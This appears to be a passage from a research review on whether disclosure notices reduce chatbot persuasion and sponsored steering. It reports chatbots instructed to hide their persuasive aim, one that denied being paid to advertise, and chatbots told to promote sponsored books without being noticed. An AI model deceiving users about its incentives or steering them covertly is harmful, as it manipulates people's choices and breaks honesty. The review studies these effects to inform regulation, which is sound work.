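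People who saw the AI label rated the messages 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also answered fewer questions about the content correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as learning 17% less, but the 17% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer. People got about 79% of the questions right, so the drop is roughly 3 percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. A badge denying any use of AI did not reduce learning, so the AI label probably did more than distract people.

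Hiding the use of AI was riskier for the CDC itself. Another group finished reading before learning that the agency had been using AI without saying so. They trusted the CDC half a point less than people who saw the label from the start.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had ChatGPT write eight posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, four accurate and four repeating debunked rumors about food and health. Each of 433 Chinese participants rated all eight, some with a red label stating that AI had generated the text. The label made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. On a five-point scale, it lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and, by the paper's estimates, raised that of false posts by about 0.7 points.

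Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler possibility is that the label led people to pay less attention to the content. Lin and Zhang had deliberately selected accurate posts that readers found credible and false posts that readers found doubtful, so less attention would pull both kinds of rating toward the middle. Either explanation would count against using such a label to encourage scrutiny. However, the result rests on eight posts in one country, and most earlier studies found that AI labels lower credibility across the board.

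### Could the same happen with an assistant?

Some of these problems depend only on the person reading the notice. Users can discount an assistant's suggestions too little for the same reasons that students did with advice about jars of coins, and perhaps more easily, because many answers contain no number to adjust. Users might also take a disclosed training objective, such as "We trained this assistant on millions of user ratings," as evidence of quality. Researchers have not tested whether they do.

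Social pressure is less likely to carry over to AI assistants. A model loses no income and feels no offense when a user ignores its advice, and the user usually decides alone. In the dice experiment, disclosure still had a sizable effect on people who chose in private, but they knew that a human adviser would lose a reward if they ignored the advice. It is an open question whether anyone feels a similar obligation to a chatbot or to the company behind it. This seems most plausible with companion apps, whose users can become attached to a character.

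The advisers' reactions matter most, because they caused much of the harm in Cain's experiments. A banner above the chat won't change how a fixed model behaves, but the company can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. Suppose a shopping assistant earns fees from sellers, and a new notice reduces sales. If the company keeps training the assistant to increase sales, the training will favor whatever wording overcomes users' caution. The result would look like strategic exaggeration even if nobody had planned it.

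Moral licensing could make the people who write an assistant's instructions or choose its training objective feel freer to approve a pushier assistant once the terms of service mention that it earns commissions. A model told in its system prompt that users had been warned might also behave differently, because it learned from text written by people who use disclosure as an excuse. Both ideas are speculative, and no experiment described here tested either one.

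Trials that keep the chatbot fixed and vary only the notice, like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, can't detect this kind of backfire, because they measure only how users respond. A law requiring such notices would also affect developers. Testing that effect would be cheap. Researchers could pay people to write system prompts for a shopping assistant, with a bonus for each sale, and tell half of them that customers will see a notice about the bonus. They could then compare how hard the two groups' assistants push customers to buy.

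Sah and Loewenstein's results give a reason to hope that developers would respond well to a disclosure requirement. A company that had to disclose sellers' fees might refuse them and publicize the fact. This could work for fees and advertising, which a company can do without. It would work less well for a training objective, because a company could give less weight to users' approval but would still have to train the assistant toward something.

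## Trials of telling users that a chatbot is trying to change their mind

Several trials from 2026 tested whether warnings still help when the persuader is a chatbot, which can answer people's objections. In most, people learned that someone had instructed the chatbot to persuade them, or that chatbots can receive such instructions. None of the trials disclosed a training objective or an engagement incentive.

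### How researchers measure a chatbot's influence

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured people's opinions before and after a chat in which the chatbot argued for a set position. Later trials also used this design. The experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

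Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for those told to lead with facts and evidence. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Instructing chatbots to use facts also led them to make more errors. Under this instruction, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. People who resist such a chatbot are therefore resisting both true and false claims.

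Hackenburg and colleagues also optimized some chatbots for persuasion more literally. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score, much as Chai's chatbot did for engagement. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9. The researchers didn't test any disclosure notices, though, and later disclosure trials used ordinary models instructed to persuade.

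### A notice that reveals the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the facts-and-evidence instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues, along with 60 issues on which people had been unusually easy to persuade. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Participants rated one policy and then chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that represented "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot had no information about which notice, if any, a participant had seen.

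Participants in the two groups with notices first saw a card that they could not skip for ten seconds. In the identity group, the card carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and told participants they were talking to a chatbot. In the intent group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, and said it would use facts, data and expert opinions. A shorter banner stayed on screen throughout the chat.

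| Notice | Banner during the chat | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot." | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | "AI-generated content — this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). That is 0.25 standard deviations, less than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings about human persuaders. But the chatbot was also less persuasive to begin with. It moved unwarned people by a little under half a standard deviation, whereas the message in Fukada's experiment moved unwarned people by 1.39 standard deviations.

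The remaining 6.3 points are close to the roughly 7 points by which Hackenburg and colleagues' one-way messages moved people without a warning, so a conversation with a warning may be about as persuasive as a written message without one. This comparison is loose because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose issues on which people are persuadable.

The researchers wanted to show that the identity disclosure had no meaningful effect. Failing to find an effect would not have been enough, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. They therefore decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out anything larger. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1, well within that margin.

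Of the people who saw the identity notice, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, including those who saw no notice, 98 to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Among the people who saw no notice, 29.5% thought they remembered one.

The intent disclosure made people more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing (by 0.5 points), found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.6 points) and felt colder toward the chatbot, though no angrier. The chat logs are consistent with these reports. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched them for phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", and found at least one in 15.5% of the conversations with the intent disclosure, compared with about 7% in the other two groups.

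People who had read the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The identity disclosure had no such effect. A campaign that had to publish its chatbot's instructions might therefore tone them down, much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers refused payments they would have had to disclose. It might also write a vague or misleading notice, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

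### A warning about chatbots in general

Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning about language models, which a company could show without revealing anything about its own assistant. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome was the average of four opinion ratings and a choice of which of two housing organizations should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift in this average by 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9).

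In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Some participants also read that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular statement. This longer warning, which counts as an intent disclosure, reduced the shift by 3.5 points.

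The experiment was too small to show whether people need to be told which side the chatbot will take. The two warnings had nearly identical results, perhaps because the chatbot's first message reveals its side. But going by the reported test, the true difference between them could be about 3 points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of either warning. Knowing the direction might also matter more with an assistant whose slant is harder to spot than that of a chatbot arguing openly for one side.

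Orchinik and Rand's headline figure, a 48% reduction in persuasion, depends on how they averaged their results. They calculated the percentage reduction for each of 32 combinations of warning and topic (or style of argument), then averaged those percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points. People without a warning shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. However, the two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

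The 8.4 figure may also overstate the persuasion. The chatbots argued against each participant's initial position unless it was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and here that drift would look like persuasion. If so, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the real effect. About half is a reasonable rough estimate, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's similar result, which doesn't have this problem, makes it more believable.

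The warnings lowered trust in generative AI as a whole by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and the true drop is unlikely to be more than about 2.4 points.

### Why the label "AI" has such mixed effects

Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI, which probably explains why telling them so had no effect. Other experiments have used labels that told people something they didn't know.

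Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every argument, but the researchers told readers that the author was an expert AI model, told them it was a human policy expert, or named no author. When they named no author, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the argument, so many readers learned something new from the AI label, and nearly all of them believed it. The arguments moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). The researchers suggest that arguments based on facts and logic are credible whoever writes them. Calling the model an "expert" may also have kept the AI label from making the arguments less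 persuasive.

Live chats have produced less consistent results. In four sets of experiments, a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes chats about everyday opinions. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the model argued against conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs that participants held. The model argued against participants' COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), and against their false political beliefs in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025).

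| Topic of the chat | Supposed human | Effect of saying "AI" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday opinions, such as when to exercise | Another participant | More persuasion |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | An "expert" | No significant difference |
| False political beliefs | An expert (or a layperson) | Less persuasion than with the expert |
| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | About half as much persuasion |

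Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, but argue less with an AI because they think its position is fixed. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however". When the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. Tomaino reports that the advantage disappeared when participants couldn't reply to the message. This fits the result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose readers couldn't reply either.

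Which human the AI is compared with may explain some of the other differences. People may be keen to argue with another participant about morning exercise but more inclined to listen to an expert. The AI would then have an advantage over a peer but not over an expert, as Boissin and colleagues and Goel found.

Ballot and colleagues' result doesn't fit this account. The supposed humans in their study weren't experts, yet they were nearly twice as persuasive as the AI. Participants saw the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom, but they did not argue with it significantly less. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is health, and that they have become warier of it in general since Boissin and colleagues ran their study.

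Flaws in the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been the most suspicious in the human group, and nobody removed equally suspicious people from the AI group. Excluding them only from the human group would make the human look more persuasive. In Boissin and colleagues' study, only 45% of those who talked to the "expert" clearly took it for a human, and 21% suspected an AI, which would hide a real difference. Tomaino's article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large an effect there is to explain.

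These puzzles hardly matter for an assistant that everyone knows is an AI, because users learn nothing new from being told. They matter more for bots that pass as people online. If Tomaino is right, disclosing that such a bot is an AI could make some users argue less and give in more.

His account also suggests that intent disclosure worked for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr because it got people to argue. Their evidence can't settle this, because they asked about counterarguing after people had given their final opinions, and people who resisted for some other reason would also have disagreed more in the chat. But Petty and Cacioppo's students who only listed their thoughts on the topic, without a warning, resisted about as well as those who were warned. Researchers could test this idea with a chatbot by showing one group an intent disclosure and another a suggestion to argue back.

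### When the chatbot is right

Reducing persuasion is not clearly a success if the chatbot's arguments are good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated fact-check on the 12,681 factual claims in their study's conversations and found 95.7% accurate, so the people who read the intent disclosure were resisting mostly true statements. Their resistance may still have been reasonable, because a campaign can pick true facts that favor its policy, and most policies have no correct level of support.

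DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied questions on which experts largely agree. They found 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk each person round to the view of most academic economists, with instructions to be persuasive but not to deceive. Before the chat, participants saw one of four screens:

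- a blank screen;
- a notice that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth";
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party the participant opposed;
- a similar warning with facts and a photo linking Sam Altman to that party.

The warnings told users about a supposed slant in the training data and, in one case, the chief executive's politics. None mentioned that the chatbot had instructions to persuade, so they are closer to warnings about its behavior than disclosures of intent.

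Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training data made this drop 23% smaller, and the version that also mentioned Altman made it 28% smaller (16 to 40%). Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely changed their minds fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, warned people didn't withdraw from the conversation. Those who saw the warning about Altman wrote and argued more, and afterward they trusted AI chatbots slightly less, by 0.1 standard deviations.

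Democrats read that the chatbot leaned right, and Republicans read that the same chatbot leaned left. The researchers used only real facts and photos for the part about Altman, who has donated to Democrats and to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The warnings show how a notice can itself persuade through its choice of facts, since each group saw only those that would put it off. A rival company or a politician could use the same method to discredit an assistant that was giving good advice.

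The general notice, unlike the partisan warnings, did not detectably weaken the correction. This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a general warning reduced persuasion. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice was about a fault that developers were trying to fix. People may discount a source more when they suspect its motives than when they hear that it makes mistakes. But the two studies also differed in topic and in whether the chatbot was defending an expert consensus, so this explanation is only a guess.

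*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the idea that people can tell bad arguments from good ones without a warning. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was told to argue for or against it and was allowed to lie. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the ones that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, without any notice to users.

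Whether a general warning helps depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose an assistant moves people 10 points toward the truth in eight of ten conversations and 10 points away from it in the other two. On average, people end up 6 points closer to the truth. A warning that halves every shift reduces that gain to 3 points. If the assistant instead misleads people in eight of ten conversations, they end up 6 points further from the truth on average, and the same warning reduces that to 3.

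This favors showing an intent disclosure only when somebody has instructed the assistant to persuade, rather than putting a general warning on every chat. Even then, the warning might make a health service's chatbot less effective at persuading people of something true. None of these trials compared sound with unsound arguments, so they can't show whether warnings made anyone better at telling them apart.

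### Did opinions change, or only answers?

All of these results rest largely on people's reports of their own opinions. Someone who has just read that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. She might report 52 when she thinks 60. Without a notice, participants may instead overstate how much their opinions changed, if they guess that the researchers want to see a change.

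Some evidence suggests this is not the whole explanation. People who had read Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure were about twice as likely to voice disagreement during the chat, before anyone asked for their final opinion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice also told people to be careful, yet people who saw it reported being corrected about as much as those who saw no notice. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a decision about real money, but that decision made up only a fifth of the outcome measure, and they do not report it separately. A better test would ask for people's opinions weeks later, in a survey with no visible link to the chat.

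Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions before they showed any notice, as did Orchinik and Rand. The early opinion shifts that can distort research on forewarning therefore don't make their notices look more protective than they were.

### Which part of the notice mattered

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card combined several elements, including an order for the chatbot to hide its aim, and people may have reacted to this secrecy more than to the attempt to persuade them. A company that discloses its assistant's aim has no reason to give such an order, and a notice without it might have less effect. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning still reduced persuasion without mentioning a secret order.

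The card's length may have made it less effective. About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure couldn't correctly recall it afterward. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it, compared with 6.7 points on average in the same analysis.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested disclosing only a chatbot's method of persuasion. They had 24 people debate a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its arguments. Before they knew this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not.

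Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Ratings of persuasiveness fell, and the chatbot's advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but people's opinions moved toward the chatbot's side about as much as before. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The result resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warnings can change how people judge a chatbot without changing its influence. The evidence is weak because a study of 24 people could easily have missed a change in influence, and because the disclosure always came before the last two conversations, so fatigue or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings.

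### Outside a paid survey

Participants in the trials of notices saw a notice once, or one set of notices in a single session. A regular user might see the same one several times a day and soon stop reading it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. In their study, nearly three in ten people remembered a label that wasn't there, which suggests that many people no longer pay much attention to AI labels. People would probably start ignoring a warning sooner if it appeared on every chat than if it appeared only when an assistant had instructions to persuade.

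It is also unknown how long the protection lasts after a single chat. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the same share remained with and without a notice, the shift would fall from 6.3 to about 2.5 points with a notice and from 12.6 to about 5 points without one, so the notice would still halve the effect. But if people forgot the warning and remembered the chatbot's facts, the gap would be smaller.

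Participants also couldn't ignore the chatbot, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation before anyone could move on. People who quit the survey lost the chance to complete paid work. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card, only five in the identity group and ten in the intent group quit before the chat began. Those who stayed did not rush the conversation, and people with the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice (3.4 against 3.0).

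Outside a trial, a person who reads that a campaign's chatbot has instructions to change her opinion can close the window and avoid its persuasion completely. The trials don't measure this benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot, so the trials may also exaggerate the danger. An assistant that is also helping with a tax return or a travel booking is harder to leave. People in these trials lost nothing by distrusting the chatbot, so the trials can't show how much a warning would help someone who still needed its answer.

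## Trials of sponsorship notices, from advertisements to chatbots

People who argue about politics with a campaign's chatbot can see that it is taking a side, but a paid recommendation often looks like ordinary advice. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore want advertisers to label paid recommendations. The usual label, "Sponsored", is an incentive disclosure because it shows that somebody paid but not how the payment affected the content. Researchers studied such labels in television programs, blogs and social media long before testing them in chatbots. None of the labels in these studies disclosed a training objective.

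### Labels that readers miss

In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook post with a photo of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. The post came from either Beckham or Illy, and about half of the participants saw it with Facebook's "Sponsored" label. When the researchers later showed these people the label again, 59% did not recognize it. Of those whose post had no label, 8% thought they had seen one. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies of such disclosures and also found that awareness of them was low.

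When the post came from Beckham, people who did notice the label agreed more strongly that the post was advertising (6.07 on a seven-point scale, against 4.98 without a label), a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes was smaller. The researchers estimated that recognizing the advertisement raised distrust of the post by about 0.35 standard deviations and lowered people's intention to like or share it by about 0.2. The label changed none of these measures on Illy's own post, presumably because people expect a coffee company to advertise coffee.

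These figures leave out everyone who missed the label. They may also exaggerate its effect, because people who notice labels may be better at spotting advertisements anyway, although Boerman and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it. Across both versions of the post, average agreement that it was advertising was 5.65 among everyone shown a label, including those who missed it, and 5.52 among people shown no label. The difference is 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This comparison is more relevant to a regulator, because people can miss a label even when the law requires it.

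*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets with about 279,000 respondents. Sponsorship labels made people more likely to recognize and resist advertising, and lowered their opinion of the brand and its credibility. But the labels had no significant effect on what people intended to do, such as buy the product. They also made people more likely to recognize the brand later, so they can give the advertiser a little extra publicity.

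The meta-analysis separates two parts of persuasion knowledge that a label might activate: recognizing that something is an advertisement and understanding that it is meant to change one's mind. In a statistical model, recognition predicted better memory for the brand but not opinions of it, while understanding the intent did predict opinions. The model rests on correlations between people's answers, so it can't prove cause and effect. But it suggests that a label may fail even when people read it correctly, if they don't think about what the advertiser is trying to do.

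The timing of a disclosure may also matter. According to Eisend and colleagues, research by Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013) suggests that a disclosure after the sponsored content lowers opinions of the brand more than an earlier one, because it activates more persuasion knowledge. Campbell and colleagues also found that disclosure could make people less likely to name the brand from memory, which they attributed to deliberate correction. For example, a viewer who has just learned that a company paid to appear in a program might leave that company out when asked to list coffee brands. A late disclosure gives people a definite impression to correct, but research on the sleeper effect suggests that such corrections may wear off sooner than the protection from an earlier warning.

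### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can work a product into its answer, whereas an advertisement on Facebook is a separate post. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *GenAI Advertising* with a system built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. The system inferred each user's interests and personality from the chat, picked a product related to the topic, and prompted the model to mention it subtly.

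The researchers told 179 Americans that they were studying a chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabeled ones, and some saw advertisements in answers marked with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. Clicking the link opened a window that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

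About half of the people shown the link did not notice it, and only a few clicked on it. Most people who saw advertisements noticed that the chatbot had mentioned brands, but many assumed it had picked well-known names by itself. One participant thought an answer mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

Participants who became suspicious tended to ask the chatbot about it. About 18 questioned it about the advertising or told it to stop, for example by asking it to remove a passage about Nike. One reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. If users expect to learn about sponsorship by asking, an on-screen label does little good when the assistant's instructions allow it to deny the sponsorship.

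Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabeled advertisements than when they contained none. Some had mistaken the advertisers' links for references. Ratings with labeled advertisements fell between the two. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot and the advertised products, not purchases, so their study can't show whether the label reduced the advertisements' influence.

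The study also exposed a practical problem with labels. In one participant's cover letter, the chatbot wrote that the applicant, a teacher, used the design platform Canva to make classroom materials. The "Sponsored" link sat below the chatbot's answer, so copying the letter into an email would have left the link out.

### The bookshop experiment

Salvi and colleagues measured choices by having 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each pick one book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 well-liked Kindle titles. Most participants used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3. For each request, the chatbot found five suitable books, and the software picked one of them at random as sponsored. The other fifth of participants used an ordinary search page,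 where two of the ten books on each page were sponsored and appeared at the top.

Because sponsorship was random, it was unrelated to how well a book suited the reader. Someone unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
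| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of sponsored books among those they named as favored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When participants in the labeled version reported bias, 87% of the books they named were sponsored.

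Putting sponsored books first had little effect, either on the search page or in the chat. The increase came from the instruction to persuade. Chatbots with that instruction wrote 67 more words about the sponsored book than about the others, praised it in superlatives and often explained why it was perfect for the reader. They also attached caveats to the other four books or described them flatly. Outright false claims were rare.

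In the version with a notice, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The notice combined an incentive disclosure with something close to an intent disclosure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### How much the notice could have helped

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the notice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the notice may still have had an effect. The two shares have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1.

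Without a notice, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, 41.2 points more than chance. The notice reduced this effect of the promotion by 5.7 points, or about 14%, with a confidence interval running from a 31% reduction to a 3% increase. Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, a quarter of the total effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

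The result does rule out a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure halved the effect of a political chatbot, and a notice that worked equally well here would have lowered the share by about 20 points. The largest plausible fall is 15 points, even after widening the interval to correct for the ten comparisons between versions.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers ran the version without a notice in January 2026 and the version with one in February, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two. They also gave the chatbots different instructions, telling the one without a notice to hide the sponsorship and the one with a notice to disclose it whenever it mentioned a sponsored book.

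The second difference may have affected the results for GPT-5.2. With the notice, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 10 points on average for four of the models, but rose from 47.6% to 60.0% for GPT-5.2. Perhaps GPT-5.2 promoted books less eagerly when it also had to deceive people, in which case the notice reduced sponsored choices more than the overall average suggests. But each of these percentages comes from only about 80 people, and because GPT-5.2 was singled out after the results were known, its difference from the other models could be due to chance.

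Otherwise the chatbots promoted sponsored books in almost the same way with and without the notice. Unlike Cain's human advisers, they did not push harder to make up for it. Occasionally they used the disclosure as a selling point, presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

### Why a label may not change the choice

It isn't clear how many people read the labels. The survey asked whether participants had noticed "any bias" in the chatbot's recommendations, and 40% of those with the notice said yes. Some of the others may have seen the labels but answered no because they didn't consider open advertising biased. A direct question about the labels would have distinguished people who missed them from people who saw them and ignored them.

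Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants saw that a book was sponsored but did not connect this with the chatbot's enthusiasm for it. This would fit the meta-analysis's distinction between recognizing an advertisement and understanding its intent. The label and the advertisement are in the same box on a search page, so a reader can skip both, whereas the chatbot labels one book but uses its descriptions of all five to persuade.

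A reader who sees the label might ignore the chatbot's praise for the sponsored thriller but still believe what it says about the other four books, which have no labels. If it says that one starts slowly and another isn't for everyone, the thriller can still look best. Across the three versions with persuasion, caveats about the other books were the strongest predictor of choosing the sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of them. The chatbots weren't assigned specific tactics, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that labeling only the promoted item leaves much of the persuasion unmarked.

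The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, so anyone who distrusted the chatbot's descriptions had to judge the books by their covers, ratings and the like. In the political trials, a person who distrusted the chatbot could keep her old opinion, but a shopper who has never heard of any of the five books has no opinion to keep and still has to pick one.

She also had little reason to make the effort. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and about two-thirds took the dollar. Wood and Quinn found that forewarnings had almost no effect when people had little at stake, so the notice might work better when people are choosing a laptop or a pension than when they are choosing a free novel.

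The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let participants change their minds about the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three versions with persuasion, including 5.0 points among people who had seen labels and a warning all along and 5.2 among those who had seen neither. On the search page it fell by only 1.2 points, so being asked twice doesn't explain the change.

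People who had fully taken in the notice should have had less to learn from this explanation than the others. But people shown the notice reacted just as strongly, which suggests that many had not taken it in. The explanation differed from the notice in wording as well as timing, since it described the study as being about manipulation, a word that might put anyone off a book. Even so, about 85% of those in the labeled version who had first kept their book kept it again.

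Changing the chatbot's behavior mattered far more than the notice. When it was instructed to persuade without being noticed, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points, half the total effect. These instructions required descriptions of similar length for all five books, and the chatbots also became less lopsided in other ways. The aim was to deceive people more effectively, and this worked, as the detection score fell to 9.5%. But the drop in sponsored choices also suggests that a rule requiring even-handed descriptions could protect shoppers more than a label, without relying on them to notice anything. Salvi and colleagues similarly propose limiting persuasive techniques, independently auditing chatbots' instructions, and separating product recommendations from sales.

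### When the sponsored product suits the buyer

All this assumes that steering people toward sponsored books is bad for them, which the experiment doesn't establish. Before learning about the sponsorship, 38% of the people whose chatbot openly pushed a book kept the book they had chosen instead of taking the dollar, compared with 33% of those who used the search page. That difference could be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots convinced people and did not merely pressure them into a choice.

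Participants could be genuinely convinced of their choice and still be mistaken, because they hadn't read the books. The descriptions that persuaded them to choose a book would also have made them value it more. Asking them again after they had finished the book would be a better test.

Whether steering harms a reader depends on how well she would have chosen without it. Suppose she would rate the five suggested books 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10 after reading them. If fair descriptions would have led her to her favorite, a chatbot that talks her into one of the five at random leaves her 3 points worse off on average, because the average rating is 6. She loses nothing on average if she would have picked at random anyway. Real advertisers don't promote at random, and a publisher that pays to reach only the readers most likely to enjoy a thriller may leave them better off than a random pick would.

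Other sponsors pay for promotion because their product would sell poorly without it. People who took the overpriced hotel that Poonsiriwong and colleagues' chatbot promoted were clearly worse off. Participants in the bookshop study got their books free, so sponsorship couldn't hurt them in the most obvious way, by leading them to overpay. In a real shop, the seller has to recover its advertising fee, and the product with the largest fee may also have the largest markup.

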